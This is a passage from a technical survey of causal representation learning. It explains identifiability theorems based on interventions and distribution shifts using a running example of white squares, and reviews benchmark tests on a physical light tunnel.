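Labels and time segments can make latent variables identifiable because the latent distribution varies with them, but the theorems that use them assume that the latent variables are independent once the label or segment is known. Variables that cause one another usually break this assumption. A learner can sometimes still recover both the variables and the causal links between them if each new dataset comes from an experiment that changed a single variable.

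### Structural causal models

A structural causal model expresses each variable as a function of its direct causes, called its parents, and a noise term of its own:

Vᵢ := fᵢ(parents of Vᵢ, Uᵢ)

The noises U₁, …, Uₙ are independent, and the links from parents to children form a directed acyclic graph. LiNGAM is the special case with linear functions and non-Gaussian noise. The joint density is the product of the conditional densities p(vᵢ | parents of Vᵢ), each called a mechanism.

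An intervention replaces one or more mechanisms and leaves the others unchanged. A perfect intervention cuts a variable off from its parents and gives it a new distribution. A do-intervention is a perfect intervention that fixes the variable at a constant. An imperfect intervention changes a variable's mechanism without cutting it off from its parents.

Suppose that the white square tends to be larger the further right it is:

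V₁ = U₁ and V₂ = V₁ + U₂

Here V₁ is the position and V₂ the half-width, each measured from its mean, and both noises are standard normal. If we could observe position and half-width directly, a single intervention would show which causes which, because moving the squares changes their sizes but resizing them does not move them. A learner given only images has to find the variables and the causal links between them at the same time.

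### The independent noises as a rival explanation

The noise U₂ equals V₂ − V₁, the half-width minus the position, which is the left edge with its sign reversed. Position and left edge are therefore independent. A second model could use these two as its latent variables, with no causal link between them, and convert them to position and half-width as the first step of its mixing function. It would produce every image exactly as often as the true model does. Von Kügelgen, Besserve and colleagues call this the spurious ICA solution in *Nonparametric Identifiability of Causal Representations from Unknown Interventions* (2023). Every structural causal model has one, because we can always write the variables as functions of the noises.

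The table shows how four datasets look under the two descriptions.

| Dataset | Position and half-width | Position and left edge |
|---|---|---|
| No intervention | Variances 1 and 2, covariance 1 | Variances 1 and 1, covariance 0 |
| Variance of U₂ raised to 4 | Variances 1 and 5, covariance 1 | Variances 1 and 4, covariance 0 |
| Variance of position raised to 4 | Variances 4 and 5, covariance 4 | Variances 4 and 1, covariance 0 |
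| Half-width cut off from position, with variance 1 | Variances 1 and 1, covariance 0 | Variances 1 and 2, covariance 1 |

Changing only the noise of the half-width doesn't help, because it is the same as a perfect intervention on the left edge. Changing the position doesn't help either, since the position has no parents. In the first three datasets, position and left edge stay independent and only one of them changes at a time.

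In the last dataset, position and left edge become dependent. If these were the latent variables, the intervention would have created a link between them, which a perfect intervention cannot do. The intervention only removes a link if the variables are position and half-width.

An imperfect intervention would be less informative. Suppose it changes V₂ = V₁ + U₂ to V₂ = 3V₁ + U₂. A learner could replace V₂ with V₂ + cV₁ for almost any number c, and the effect of V₁ would then rise from 1 + c to 3 + c instead of from 1 to 3. The learner can therefore infer from the data that V₁ comes before V₂, but cannot determine V₂ itself. A perfect intervention removes the effect of V₁ on V₂, so V₂ + cV₁ would still depend on V₁ unless c = 0.

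### Linear mixing

*Linear Causal Disentanglement via Interventions* (Squires, Seigal and colleagues, 2022) proves that, for linear causal models with linear mixing, observational data (data without interventions) and one perfect intervention on each latent variable identify the causal graph and the variables up to order and scale. In the worst case, fewer interventions are not enough. Imperfect interventions that change the weights of the links reveal only whether one variable is a direct or indirect cause of another.

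The learner need not know which variable each experiment changed. It can compare precision matrices, which are the inverses of covariance matrices. In the example, the precision matrix of (V₁, V₂) changes as follows:

- When the variance of position rises to 4, the upper left entry falls by 0.75 and nothing else changes, so the difference has rank 1.
- When the half-width is cut off from the position, the difference has rows (−1, 1) and (1, 0), so its rank is 2.

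In general, a perfect intervention gives a difference of rank 1 if the variable has no parents and rank 2 otherwise, and invertible linear mixing preserves these ranks. The rank-1 difference identifies position up to scale, and half-width is then the only linear combination of the observations that is uncorrelated with position in the other interventional dataset. In larger graphs, the algorithm starts with variables that have no parents. At each step, it selects a dataset whose difference adds exactly one new direction to those already found.

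Squires and colleagues also fitted the model to data on lung cancer cells with different mutations, treated the fitted parameters as the truth, and recovered them from data simulated with those parameters. Because the fitted effects were small, they used between one million and 100 million simulated samples. The original study had 90,000 cells, so identifiability in principle may be of limited use with a dataset of that size.

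Varıcı, Acartürk and colleagues (2023), in *Score-based Causal Representation Learning with Interventions*, keep the linear mixing but allow nonlinear causal models. They use the score, the gradient of the log density. An intervention on one variable changes the score only in the coordinates of that variable and its parents, because the altered mechanism involves no others. For example, raising the variance of position changes one coordinate if the latent variables are position and half-width, but both if they are the left and right edges. A learner can therefore rule out the two edges as the latent variables by looking for sparse changes in the score. To rule out position and left edge, it also needs the independence that a perfect intervention creates, because that pair has the same number of changed coordinates as position and half-width. *Score-based Causal Representation Learning* (2024)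 extends the approach to general mixing functions.

### Polynomial and general mixing

In *Interventional Causal Representation Learning*, Ahuja, Mahajan and colleagues (2022) assume that the mixing function is a polynomial but make almost no assumptions about the latent distribution. If the learned decoder is a polynomial of the same degree, the learned variables must be linear functions of the true ones plus a constant. For instance, if both polynomials have degree 2, a learned variable cannot be quadratic in the true ones, because squaring it in the learned decoder would give terms of degree 4, which the mixing function does not have.

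A do-intervention then isolates a single variable. All the images from the experiment share one value of the targeted variable, so the learner looks for a coordinate that is constant across them. A linear combination that included any other latent variable would vary. The coordinate must therefore be the targeted variable, up to shift and scale. This argument doesn't depend on causation, so selecting the images with one particular background colour would also work. Other perfect interventions may leave some latent variables linearly mixed.

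The polynomial assumption is essential here. *Learning Linear Causal Representations from Interventions under General Nonlinear Mixing* (Buchholz, Rajendran and colleagues, 2023) shows that do-interventions do not guarantee even linear identifiability for general mixing functions. Each do-intervention produces data only on a thin slice of the latent space, so a nonlinear transformation that swirls the latent space in a region outside all the slices can leave every dataset unchanged.

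Buchholz and colleagues instead assume a linear Gaussian causal model and perfect interventions that leave some randomness in the targeted variable. The difference between the log densities of an interventional dataset and the observational data is then a quadratic function of the latent variables. The mixing function distorts this quadratic, but one can still tell from its level sets whether its rank is 1 or 2. They start with the variables that have no parents and work down the graph to prove that the latent variables are identifiable up to a linear map. By the theorem of Squires and colleagues, the variables are then identifiable up to order and scale. If every intervention only changes the noise of a variable that has parents, any causal graph fits the data.

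To apply the result, they train a classifier to distinguish each interventional dataset from the observational one, and give its last layer the quadratic form the theory predicts. On rendered images of five balls, whose ten coordinates were the causally related latent variables, the method reached an MCC of 0.94, compared with 0.31 for an ordinary VAE. These interventions all shifted their target's mean. When interventions changed only variances, training often failed to find the best solution, although the theorem covers that case too.

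### Pairs from before and after an intervention

*Weakly supervised causal representation learning* (Brehmer et al., 2022) allows both the causal model and the mixing function to be nonlinear, but requires more informative data. The data are pairs of images showing the same system before and after a perfect intervention on at most one variable, and only the target's noise changes within a pair. If every variable is the target in some pairs, the variables are identifiable up to order and componentwise functions, and the graph is identifiable up to the same reordering.

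In the example, moving a square also increases its half-width by the same amount, so its left edge does not move. Resizing a square changes its left edge but not its position. If a learner preferred variables such that only one changes in each pair, it would therefore choose position and left edge. But after a resizing, the new half-width is independent of everything in the first image, while the new left edge still depends on the position. Brehmer and colleagues use this independence in their proof. The latent pairs for each target lie on a separate surface, so the learner can group them by target without labels. Within a group, the new value of the learned target must be independent of the first image, which is possible only if it is a function of the new value of the true target alone.

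Video of someone handling objects might approximate such pairs, but many experiments cannot provide them. For example, sequencing a cell's RNA destroys the cell, so researchers cannot measure the same cell before and after a mutation.

The table compares the main theorems. All of them assume an injective mixing function, and none requires the learner to know which variable each intervention targets.

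| Theorem | Causal model | Mixing function | Data | Recovery of variables |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squires and colleagues | Linear | Linear | Observational, one perfect intervention per variable | Order and scale |
| Varıcı and colleagues | General | Linear | Observational, one perfect intervention per variable | Order and scale |
| Ahuja and colleagues | General | Polynomial | Observational, one do-intervention per variable | Order, shift and scale |
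| Buchholz and colleagues | Linear Gaussian | General | Observational, one perfect intervention per variable | Order and scale |
| Brehmer and colleagues | General | General | Pairs from before and after perfect interventions | Order and componentwise functions |
| Von Kügelgen and colleagues, two variables | General | General | Observational, one perfect intervention per variable | Order and componentwise functions |
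| Von Kügelgen and colleagues, any number | General | General | Two perfect interventions per variable | Order and componentwise functions |

### Two variables with general mechanisms and mixing

Von Kügelgen and colleagues show that unpaired datasets can be enough for identifiability even if both the causal model and the mixing function are general. For two latent variables, they assume observational data, one perfect intervention on each variable, smooth densities that are positive everywhere, and a genericity condition.

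Let V₁ be a possible cause of V₂, and let ẑ₁ and ẑ₂ be the learned variables. Write p for the true densities, q for the learned ones, and p̃ and q̃ for the densities under intervention. Suppose first that the learner matches each dataset to the right variable. Dividing the density of the dataset with an intervention on V₁ by the observational density removes the Jacobian and the mechanism of V₂, which leaves

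p̃₁(v₁) / p₁(v₁) = q̃₁(ẑ₁) / q₁(ẑ₁)

The right side does not depend on ẑ₂. The theorem assumes that the ratio on the left always increases or always decreases with v₁, so v₁ must be a function of ẑ₁ alone.

In the dataset with an intervention on V₂, V₂ is independent of V₁, and ẑ₂ is independent of ẑ₁. For every fixed value of ẑ₁, the function from ẑ₂ to v₂ must therefore turn the same density q̃₂ into the same density p̃₂. Only one increasing function and one decreasing function can turn q̃₂ into p̃₂. The function cannot jump from one to the other as ẑ₁ varies, so v₂ depends on ẑ₂ alone. After an imperfect intervention, the densities could vary with ẑ₁, and this step would fail.

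Now suppose that V₁ does cause V₂ and that the learner swaps the two targets. It attributes the intervention on V₂ to ẑ₁, so the ratio

R = p̃₂(v₂) / p₂(v₂ | v₁)

must be a function of ẑ₁ alone. It attributes the intervention on V₁ to ẑ₂, which should not affect the distribution of ẑ₁. So R must have the same distribution in the observational data as after the intervention on V₁. The genericity condition states that it does not, and this excludes the swap.

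In the example, if the intervention makes the half-width standard normal, then log R = −V₁²/2 − V₁U₂. This averages −0.5 in the observational data and −2 when the variance of position is 4, so the condition holds. The condition would fail if the size depended only on the distance from the centre and the intervention replaced the distribution of positions with its mirror image. Von Kügelgen and colleagues argue that randomly chosen mechanisms would almost never match so exactly. This seems reasonable for unrelated mechanisms, but a symmetric system could produce such a match without fine-tuning.

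The assumption about increasing or decreasing ratios may be more restrictive. For V₂, it must hold at every value of V₁, so the intervention must tend to produce larger values of V₂ than the original mechanism does at any value of V₁, or smaller values than it does at any value of V₁. Linear Gaussian mechanisms cannot satisfy this, because changing V₁ can shift V₂ arbitrarily far in either direction.

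The method still worked in a two-variable experiment with linear Gaussian mechanisms, which fall slightly outside the theorem's assumptions. For each of 50 simulated systems, the researchers trained four models, one for each combination of right or wrong graph and right or swapped targets. The fully correct model usually had the highest likelihood on held-out data, and only that model had MCC values close to 1.

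### Any number of variables

With one intervention on each of n variables, the learner can assign the targets wrongly in n! − 1 ways, which is 5 for three variables and over 3.6 million for ten. Von Kügelgen and colleagues avoid this problem by requiring two different perfect interventions on each variable. The learner must know which two datasets share a target but need not know which variable it is. An experimenter might know that two datasets share a target after running the same apparatus at two settings.

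Dividing the densities of two such datasets cancels every mechanism except the target's. For example, if two interventions give the half-width a variance of 1 and means of 0 and 2, the log ratio is 2V₂ − 2, so the learner can calculate the half-width from the densities. In general, the ratio is a function of one true variable and also of one learned variable. If it always increases or always decreases with the true variable, the true variable must be a function of that learned variable alone. Observational data and the genericity condition are unnecessary.

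The graph can be identified under faithfulness, the assumption that causal effects along different paths do not cancel exactly. The theorem also assumes that the learner knows the number of latent variables and that their noises are independent, so there are no further hidden common causes. One could treat each common cause as another latent variable, but adding enough of them may make the mixing function non-injective.

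Von Kügelgen and colleagues conjecture that one intervention per variable is enough for identifiability with any number of variables, given suitable genericity conditions. In simulations with three variables and one intervention on each, the correct assignment of intervention targets, or an equivalent one, usually gave the highest likelihood. But trying every graph and every assignment quickly becomes impractical as the number of variables grows.

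### What all the solutions share

More interventions cannot remove the remaining ambiguity, which consists of componentwise functions and reorderings that preserve the graph. For example, if one learner uses half-width and another uses area, every intervention on half-width corresponds to an intervention on area that produces the same images.

All solutions have the same graph and the same information-theoretic strength for each causal link. The strength of the link from Vᵢ to Vⱼ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the original distribution and the one obtained by cutting the link and feeding Vⱼ an independent random copy of Vᵢ instead. With two variables, this is their mutual information, which is half a bit in the example whether size means half-width or area. A statement such as "moving the square by one unit increases V₂ by one unit" depends on the scale and does not hold in all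 solutions.

Von Kügelgen and colleagues conclude that a learner cannot predict the exact outcomes of interventions. In *What is causal about causal models and representations?*, Jørgensen, Gresele and Weichwald (2025) consider this conclusion too strong. A learner that uses area can predict what happens when someone sets the area to a given value, without knowing that another learner uses half-width.

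### Does an intervention presuppose its variable?

These theorems allow the targets of the interventions to be unknown. A biologist can expose cells to a chemical without knowing which internal process it disrupts, and the theorem assumes only that each chemical disrupts one process. This is the usual reply to the objection that the theorems seem to assume part of what is supposed to be discovered, since an experimenter who deliberately intervenes on a latent variable apparently has to know already what it is.

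This reply answers the practical worry, but the assumption that each experiment changes a single variable still affects which variables are recovered. In the first three datasets of the white square example, every change is a perfect intervention on position or on the left edge. A learner that assumes perfect interventions would return those two variables, even if we regard half-width as the real one. Von Kügelgen and colleagues acknowledge that one could define Vᵢ as the variable that changes in dataset i. Two laboratories with different equipment could therefore recover different variables from the same system, and each could satisfy the theorem.

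The assumption that each intervention changes only one latent variable is partly testable. In the linear model, such an intervention changes the precision matrix by a matrix of rank at most 2, and Squires and colleagues provide a statistical test of such implications. They do not expect every chemical to be selective enough, and suggest filtering out those that are not. Experiments that change several variables at once require different theorems.

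Jørgensen and colleagues raise a more basic difficulty. Interventions are defined in a mathematical model, so someone must decide which real-world action counts as which intervention. They illustrate this with two variables A and B that have the same covariances as position and half-width. Sofia believes that A causes B, so she predicts that setting B to 5 will not affect A. Omar does something after which B is always 5 and A is always 1. Sofia replies that he must have intervened on A as well, and she accepts an action as an intervention on B alone only when the result matches her prediction. Under that rule, no experiment could refute any causal model that fits the observational data.

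A stricter rule makes it possible to refute a model. For example, we could count an action as an intervention on B whenever it gives B the intended new distribution and creates no new dependence, whatever happens to A. Omar's result then refutes Sofia's model. But any action that actually changes both variables would also refute her model, even if A does cause B.

The choice of rule for matching interventions to actions also affects what a learner may conclude from an identifiability theorem. Jørgensen and colleagues show that even if every training dataset comes from an intervention on a single variable, the recovered model can make wrong predictions about other actions. Reliable predictions require an assumption about all possible actions, not only those in the training data. They also argue that no representation is uniquely causal, because whether it counts as causal depends on the set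 of interventions and the matching rule.

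## What weaker distribution shifts can identify

Most theorems about interventions assume that each experiment changes one latent variable and cuts it off from its causes. Many real changes do neither. A psychological treatment probably affects several mental states at once, and laboratory methods such as RNA interference often change how a gene responds to its causes without removing their influence. Data from such changes can still determine the whole causal graph, but some variables remain mixed with their causes or with one another.

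### Mixtures that general environments cannot undo

*Learning Causal Representations from General Environments* (Jin and Syrgkanis, 2023) allows any number of mechanisms to change between environments. Its main theorem assumes a linear causal model with linear mixing and the same graph in every environment. The noise variables must be independent, at most one can be Gaussian, and no two can have the same distribution.

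Suppose that white squares tend to be larger the further right they are, and brighter the larger they are. Let z₁ be position, z₂ half-width and z₃ brightness, each measured from its mean:

z₁ = ε₁, z₂ = az₁ + ε₂, z₃ = bz₂ + ε₃

The positive weights a and b differ between environments. Linear ICA recovers the noises in each environment up to order and scale, and the learner can match them across environments because their distributions differ. Written in terms of the latent variables, the noises are as follows:

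- ε₁ = z₁ in every environment.
- ε₂ = z₂ − az₁. As a varies, these expressions span all combinations of z₁ and z₂.
- ε₃ = z₃ − bz₂. As b varies, these span all combinations of z₂ and z₃.

Only one noise is always the same function of the image, up to scale, and it must be position. Half-width is the only variable, up to scale, that belongs to both of the other sets. But nothing isolates brightness, because a learner could replace it with z₂ + z₃, which equals (b + 1)z₂ + ε₃. This raises the coefficient on half-width by 1 in every environment and leaves the data unchanged.

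A latent variable can remain mixed with its surrounding parents, the parents that also directly cause all its children. Adding a multiple of such a parent to the variable changes the strength of existing links but creates no new ones. Jin and Syrgkanis prove that this mixing is unavoidable, that no other mixing remains, and that the learner can recover the graph exactly. The table applies their rule to four graphs.

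| Causal links | Half-width may be mixed with | Brightness may be mixed with |
|---|---|---|
| Position → half-width → brightness | Nothing | Half-width |
| The same, plus position → brightness | Position | Position and half-width |
| Position → brightness ← half-width | Nothing | Position and half-width |
| Half-width ← position → brightness | Position | Position |

A variable without causes is always identifiable by itself, but a variable with causes and no effects never is. Imperfect interventions therefore leave half-width ambiguous when the system contains only position and half-width, but adding a variable that half-width affects makes it identifiable.

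A perfect intervention on brightness would also determine which description is correct, for the same reason as a perfect intervention on half-width in the earlier two-variable example. An imperfect intervention that almost removes the link from half-width to brightness would not, because a weight of 0.01 in one description is 1.01 in the other, and we cannot tell from the data which link the experiment nearly removed.

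Changing many mechanisms at once can reduce the number of environments needed. With d latent variables, d environments are enough if the weights vary sufficiently. If each environment changes only one variable's mechanism, the learner may need on the order of d² environments, because the weights of a variable with many parents must vary in many directions.

In simulations with 5 to 10 latent variables, Jin and Syrgkanis's algorithm recovered about 80% of the randomly generated models. The learned variables typically matched the allowed mixtures to within 1%. Variables with surrounding parents usually differed much more from the true variables, as the theorem predicts.

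### General mixing functions

Jin and Syrgkanis prove a similar result for nonlinear causal models and general mixing functions, but it requires several environments for each variable, each changing a single mechanism, and knowledge of which environments share a target. *Causal Representation Learning from General Environments under Nonparametric Mixing* (Ng, Xie and colleagues, 2025, revised 2026) removes these requirements but assumes that each latent variable is a function of its parents plus Gaussian noise. An extension also lets the parents affect the variance of the noise.

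Their proof works upwards from the variables that have no effects. In the chain above, let z₃ = f(z₂) + ε₃, where the noise has variance σ². Brightness then appears in only one term of the log density:

−(z₃ − f(z₂))² / (2σ²)

The second derivative with respect to z₃ is −1/σ². Since this is constant, any third derivative taken at least twice with respect to z₃ is zero. Half-width also appears inside f, so the second derivative with respect to half-width generally varies if f is nonlinear. With enough variation between environments, the learner can detect this difference despite the unknown mixing function, and can therefore find a variable with no effects. Its parents are the variables it still depends on when all the others are known. The learner holds these links fixed and repeats the procedure for the remaining variables.

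When position and half-width both cause brightness but do not affect each other, Ng and colleagues note that an earlier method using only second derivatives finds just an undirected triangle. Each variable it learns may mix all three true ones. Ng and colleagues' own theorem gives the correct arrows and identifies position and half-width individually, but the learned brightness variable may still be a nonlinear mixture of all three.

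The theorem's formula requires at least 14 environments for a chain of three variables, compared with three in the linear theorem, and the derivatives of the log density must change in linearly independent ways between them. The mechanisms also cannot be linear in every environment, since the third derivatives would then all be zero. The remaining ambiguity is the same as in Jin and Syrgkanis's theorem, and the 2026 revision withdraws an earlier claim to have reduced it. The simulations covered only three latent variables, so it is unclear how well the method works with larger graphs.

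### Variables that always move together

A learner may have before-and-after pairs, as in Brehmer and colleagues' theorem, but no experiment that changes each variable separately. For this case, Li, Kaba and Ravanbakhsh (2025), in *On the Identifiability of Causal Abstractions*, allow perfect interventions on sets of variables and calculate which coarser causal model the pairs identify.

Each intervention can affect its targets and everything downstream of them. Two variables belong to the same block if every available intervention can affect either both or neither. The coarser model has one node per block, with an arrow from one block to another if any variable in the first directly causes any variable in the second.

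Suppose that a square has horizontal position x, vertical position y and brightness b, and that a lamp above makes higher squares brighter. One experiment puts the square down at a random place, which changes x and y together and can also affect b. Another resets only b. The identifiable model is

{x, y} → {b}

The learner could describe the location by x and y, or by distance and angle from a corner. The theorem guarantees that the learner can tell that location affects brightness, but not that it can tell that only height matters. If a third experiment resets x alone, each of the three variables becomes a separate block, and the only arrow runs from y to b.

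The proof groups the pairs by which variables stay the same. When an experiment changes only the brightness, both images show the same location, so the learner can isolate location as a block. This is like separating content from style, except that the learner repeats it for each kind of pair and then compares the blocks. A variable can therefore form its own block even if no experiment targets it alone. In an example by Li and colleagues, one experiment leaves variables 1, 2 and 5 unchanged and another leaves only 1 and 2, so comparing the two isolates variable 5.

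Li and colleagues argue from parsimony that the identifiable abstraction is in some ways the real ground truth. This seems too strong, because the experiment on x splits the location into two variables without changing the square or the lamp. It is safer to say that the abstraction is the most detailed causal model that the theorem guarantees can be identified from the available experiments.

A block can still have a definite causal meaning if one always intervenes on the whole block. Putting the square in the centre of the frame is the same action in either coordinate system, but changing the first coordinate while keeping the second fixed is a different action in each. *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (Zaghw, Brendel and Reizinger, 2026) proves that changing coordinates within blocks and reordering coordinates preserves every causal model built on those blocks, as long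 as one keeps track of which coordinates belong to which block. Any other transformation breaks at least one such model.

They also trained one reference autoencoder and ten others on synthetic data with two blocks. Only four of the ten reconstructed the data well enough to use. Edits to whole blocks transferred from the reference model to all four, with normalised squared errors between 0.009 and 0.012, compared with about 0.008 for plain reconstruction. The researchers used labelled examples to match blocks to concepts, so the test shows that edits can transfer between models but not that a learner could find the concepts without labels.

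### The invariance principle

Yao, Rancati and colleagues (2024), in *Unifying Causal Representation Learning with the Invariance Principle*, argue that many identifiability theorems use the same idea. Some property of some latent variables stays the same across datasets, and the learner looks for a representation with that property. They present 30 existing results as special cases. The property depends on the kind of data:

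| Data | What stays the same for some latent variables |
|---|---|
| Pairs of related views | Their values |
| Datasets with different interventions | The distribution of variables that the intervention does not affect |
| Time series | Their distribution given the previous state |
| Prediction in several domains | The error of the best predictor that uses them |

In the general theorem, an encoder identifies the invariant latent variables as a block if its output has the same invariance property and keeps all the information about those variables. The theorem requires knowing which datasets share this property. The encoder does not in general recover the variables that change.

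The theorem also requires that no smooth function with the property depends on any other latent variable. Suppose that x and y are independent Gaussians with equal variance, and that only the distribution of the square's size changes between two datasets. A learner could rotate each location around the centre by an angle that depends on the size. The rotated locations have the same distribution in both datasets, but they also depend on the size, so the condition fails. With pairs of images that show the same location at different sizes, the learner can reject this rotation because it gives the two images different outputs. Applying the theorem therefore still requires checking, for each kind of data, that the invariance is strong enough.

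Yao and colleagues also argue that the invariance need not come from a causal intervention. Their example uses a chain like the one from position through half-width to brightness. If we replace each half-width with an unrelated random number but let brightness still depend on the old half-width, the joint distribution of position and brightness stays the same, so a learner can use it as an invariance. An intervention on half-width could not do this, because brightness would then depend on the new value. In simulations with changes of this kind, they found that existing methods for interventional data needed only a suitable invariance in the distribution, not a causal intervention.

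A test of the invariance principle used videos of ants to estimate how exposure to a chemical affects grooming. Penalizing differences in prediction error across experiments reduced the bias of the estimate from about 100% of the true effect to 20% in one setting. Too strong a penalty made the results worse. The test supports invariance as a practical training aim, but it did not check whether the model had recovered the latent variables.

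### Why interventions still matter

On another view, causal variables are special because they are what interventions act on. An example from Zaghw and colleagues supports this. Let two switches x₁ and x₂ each be 0 or 1. Define y₁ as 1 if the switches differ and 0 otherwise, and let y₂ = x₂. The pairs (x₁, x₂) and (y₁, y₂) contain the same information. But turning the first switch off sets x₁ to 0, which in the second description means copying the current value of y₂ into y₁. The action is therefore an ordinary intervention on one variable only in the first description.

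The two views are compatible because recovering a variable is a different task from predicting what happens when someone changes it. Yao and colleagues themselves say that learning the causal graph often requires explicit causal assumptions, such as interventions, even when recovering the variables does not. A learner can use an invariance to decide which variables to extract, but it needs further assumptions to conclude that an available action changes one of them and leaves the mechanisms of the others unchanged.

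### Learners that can change different things

These theorems also suggest that two learners in the same world could be justified in grouping its variables differently if they have different abilities to act, although none of the theorems directly compares such learners.

Take the square again, without the lamp, so that x, y and b do not affect one another. One learner can move the square to a random place or change its brightness. Another can slide the square horizontally, or change its height and brightness together. With before-and-after pairs, the theorem of Li and colleagues gives these blocks:

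| Experiments available | Identifiable blocks |
|---|---|
| Change x and y together; change b | {x, y} and {b} |
| Change x; change y and b together | {x} and {y, b} |
| All four | {x}, {y} and {b} |

The first two groupings share no block, and neither is a coarser version of the other. More pairs from the same experiments would not resolve the difference. If the learners used the same camera and pooled their pairs, they could separate all three variables.

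*Operationalising Relative Causal Knowledge* (2026) studies agents who exchange conclusions instead of data, each reporting only their own part of a shared, hidden causal structure. It concludes that these local reports, even when valid, need not combine into a unique whole.

Given each learner's pairs, the theorem guarantees only the groupings above. Either learner might separate its variables further with an additional assumption, such as sparse influence on the pixels. If two learners arrive at the same grouping, it may be because they can change the same things.

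## Tests of causal representation learning on systems with known causes

The theorems about interventions and distribution shifts assume unlimited data and perfect training, so only experiments can show whether real networks recover the latent variables. Scoring such an experiment requires knowing the true latent variables, which are usually unknown for photographs or cell measurements. Most researchers therefore simulate data that satisfy the assumptions of their own theorem. For example, *Multi-View Causal Representation Learning with Partial Observability* (2023) first checks its theorems in a "fully controlled" synthetic setting. Such a check can expose a mistake in a proof or an algorithm, but it can't show that the assumptions hold in other data. Gamella, Bing and Runge (2025), in *Sanity Checking Causal Representation Learning on a Simple Real-World System*, see a conflict of interest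 when the only evidence for a new method comes from data that its own designers produced.

In a fairer test, someone else chooses how the latent variables become observations. The observations must contain enough information to recover those variables, and you can check this by training a network with the true values as labels. The unsupervised method should not use these labels, even to choose between training runs, because a real user would not have them. The score must also measure the property being claimed. DCI disentanglement, a common score for whether each learned coordinate predicts only one factor, can miss dropped factors, the same problem that Joshi and colleagues found in MCC.

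### A light tunnel with five controls

Gamella and colleagues used a physical device consisting of a closed tunnel with a coloured light source, two rotating polarizers, a camera and several sensors. The latent variables are the brightness settings of the red, green and blue lights and the angles θ₁ and θ₂ of the polarizers. A computer sets all five, so their true values are known.

The optics are simple. Pixel values are roughly linear in the three brightness settings, except where the camera is overexposed. The polarizers multiply the light by a factor proportional to

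cos²(θ₁ − θ₂) + β₀

where β₀ is positive because even crossed polarizers let some light through. This factor depends only on the difference between the angles, so it is the same for 0° and 30° as for 40° and 70°. But reflections from the polarizer frames form a halo around the edge of the image, which reveals each angle separately. The mixing function is therefore injective, a point that Gamella and colleagues clarified in a correction to the paper. A small network trained on 5,000 labelled images predicted the five controls with an R² of 0.976 on new images.

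Unlike most simulated data, the images are noisy. The light source flickers 2,000 times a second and the camera adds noise, so the same settings can give different images. To see whether such details matter, the researchers built a deterministic simulator of the tunnel. It models the sensors with physical equations and the camera with a neural network trained on 108,900 tunnel images. They then tested one method from each of three families on both real and simulated data.

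### The contrastive method

The first method was the classifier-based one that Buchholz and colleagues designed for interventional data. Gamella and colleagues drew the controls from a linear Gaussian causal model, which the method assumes. They collected 10,000 images without an intervention and 10,000 for an intervention on each of the five controls, or 60,000 in total, and trained the method with five random seeds.

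| | Perfect score | Real images | Simulated images |
|---|---|---|---|
| MCC | 1 | 0.285 | 0.891 |
| Errors in the causal graph | 0 | 7.6 | 2.0 |

The researchers always kept as many arrows in the learned graph as in the true one, so each wrong arrow counts as two errors, one extra and one missing. The method therefore got one arrow wrong on simulated images and almost four on real ones. A user who did not know the true graph could not choose the number of arrows this way. The five runs on real images also produced very different graphs.

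Gamella and colleagues conclude that the method is highly sensitive to noise in the mixing. They suggest that the method has to detect how each intervention changes the latent distribution, and that noise may hide these changes. The theory can be extended to noise that is simply added to the image, but in the tunnel the strength of the noise depends on the polarizer angles. Noise is a plausible explanation, but the comparison with simulated images does not isolate its effect, because the simulator also smooths out some fine reflections in the halo. Adding realistic noise to the simulated images would be a more direct test.

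### The multi-view and temporal methods

The multi-view method compares different measurements of the same scene and is meant to recover the latent variables they share. The first view was the camera image, which depends on all five controls. The second combined electrical current and light intensity readings, which depend only on the three colours. The third and fourth were sensor readings of the two polarizer angles.

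When Gamella and colleagues paired the image with the second view, the method recovered the colours fairly well, with R² of about 0.8 for red, 0.7 for green and 0.9 for blue in a search over training settings. This pair violates the theory's assumptions, because different colour settings can give similar readings in the second view. The other two pairs satisfy the assumptions and look easier, since each angle sensor almost directly measures the one variable it shares with the image. Yet the method failed on both. The sensor encoders learned the angles, but the image encoder did not. Results on simulated data were similar.

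CITRIS, a method Phillip Lippe and colleagues introduced in 2022, learns from a time series and a record of which variable an experimenter changed at each step. Gamella and colleagues programmed the red light to follow a random walk, green to follow red, and blue to follow green. The second polarizer turned towards the first when blue was brighter than red, and away from it otherwise. At most steps the computer also reset one control at random. The researchers trained CITRIS on 80,000 images from this sequence.

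CITRIS assigns a group of learned coordinates to each control. Ideally, each group predicts its own control with an R² of 1 and every other control with an R² of 0. On real images, the average R² for the matching control was 0.092, while the highest value for any other control was 0.620. On simulated images, these values were 0.120 and 0.636. The controls varied independently in the test images, so correlations between them cannot explain the high scores for the wrong controls.

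### Why the methods failed

Noise might explain why the contrastive method failed, but not why the other two did. They did about as badly on the deterministic simulator, and the theory behind CITRIS explicitly allows noisy observations.

Training is a likely cause of the multi-view method's poor result. When Gamella and colleagues trained the same image encoder with labels, it predicted the polarizer angles with an R² of 0.993, so the network could represent a good solution that the unsupervised training did not find. Other methods have had similar trouble. In an experiment on rendered images, *Score-based Causal Representation Learning* reports an MCC of 0.98 for a run in which the reconstruction error became small, and 0.49 for one in which it did not. Computing the reconstruction error requires no labels, so a user could discard the second run without knowing the true latent variables.

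The effect of sample size is less clear, because the study did not vary the number of images. The contrastive method did well with 60,000 simulated images, so that number is enough when there is no noise, but noisy images may require many more. Gamella and colleagues also cannot rule out sample size as a cause of the other two failures.

The contrastive method failed whenever the noise terms in the causal model had a nonzero mean, although in theory a general mixing function could absorb such a shift. To guard against their own mistakes, the researchers reproduced earlier synthetic experiments and got help from the designers of the contrastive and multi-view methods. They also tried 54 combinations of settings for the contrastive method on the real images, and its average score stayed between 0.18 and 0.36, though a different network architecture might still have worked. They could only choose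 among methods with usable code, so the three they tested may not be the best of their families.

The light tunnel tests assumptions about the mixing function, but not about the causal model, because the experimenters programmed the causal links between the controls. It therefore cannot show whether latent variables in nature follow the kinds of causal model that the theorems assume. A method that succeeds in the tunnel may still fail elsewhere, but failure in the tunnel is more informative, since a method meant for general use should be able to handle five controls and well-understood optics.

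Two later papers used the apparatus for easier problems in which the learner observes the variables. *Mixed-Integer Programming for Causal Discovery with Unknown Hard-Intervention Targets* (2026) gave its algorithm 40,000 rows of brightness settings and sensor readings, without revealing which colour each intervention changed. The algorithm recovered all 23 causal directions, two between the colours and 21 from the colours to the sensors. *CIDER-FM* (2026) predicts one light sensor's readings from known colour settings, with the polarizer angles hidden. Recovering the causal graph is evidently much easier when the learner doesn't have to extract the variables from pixels first.

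### A simulated robot arm

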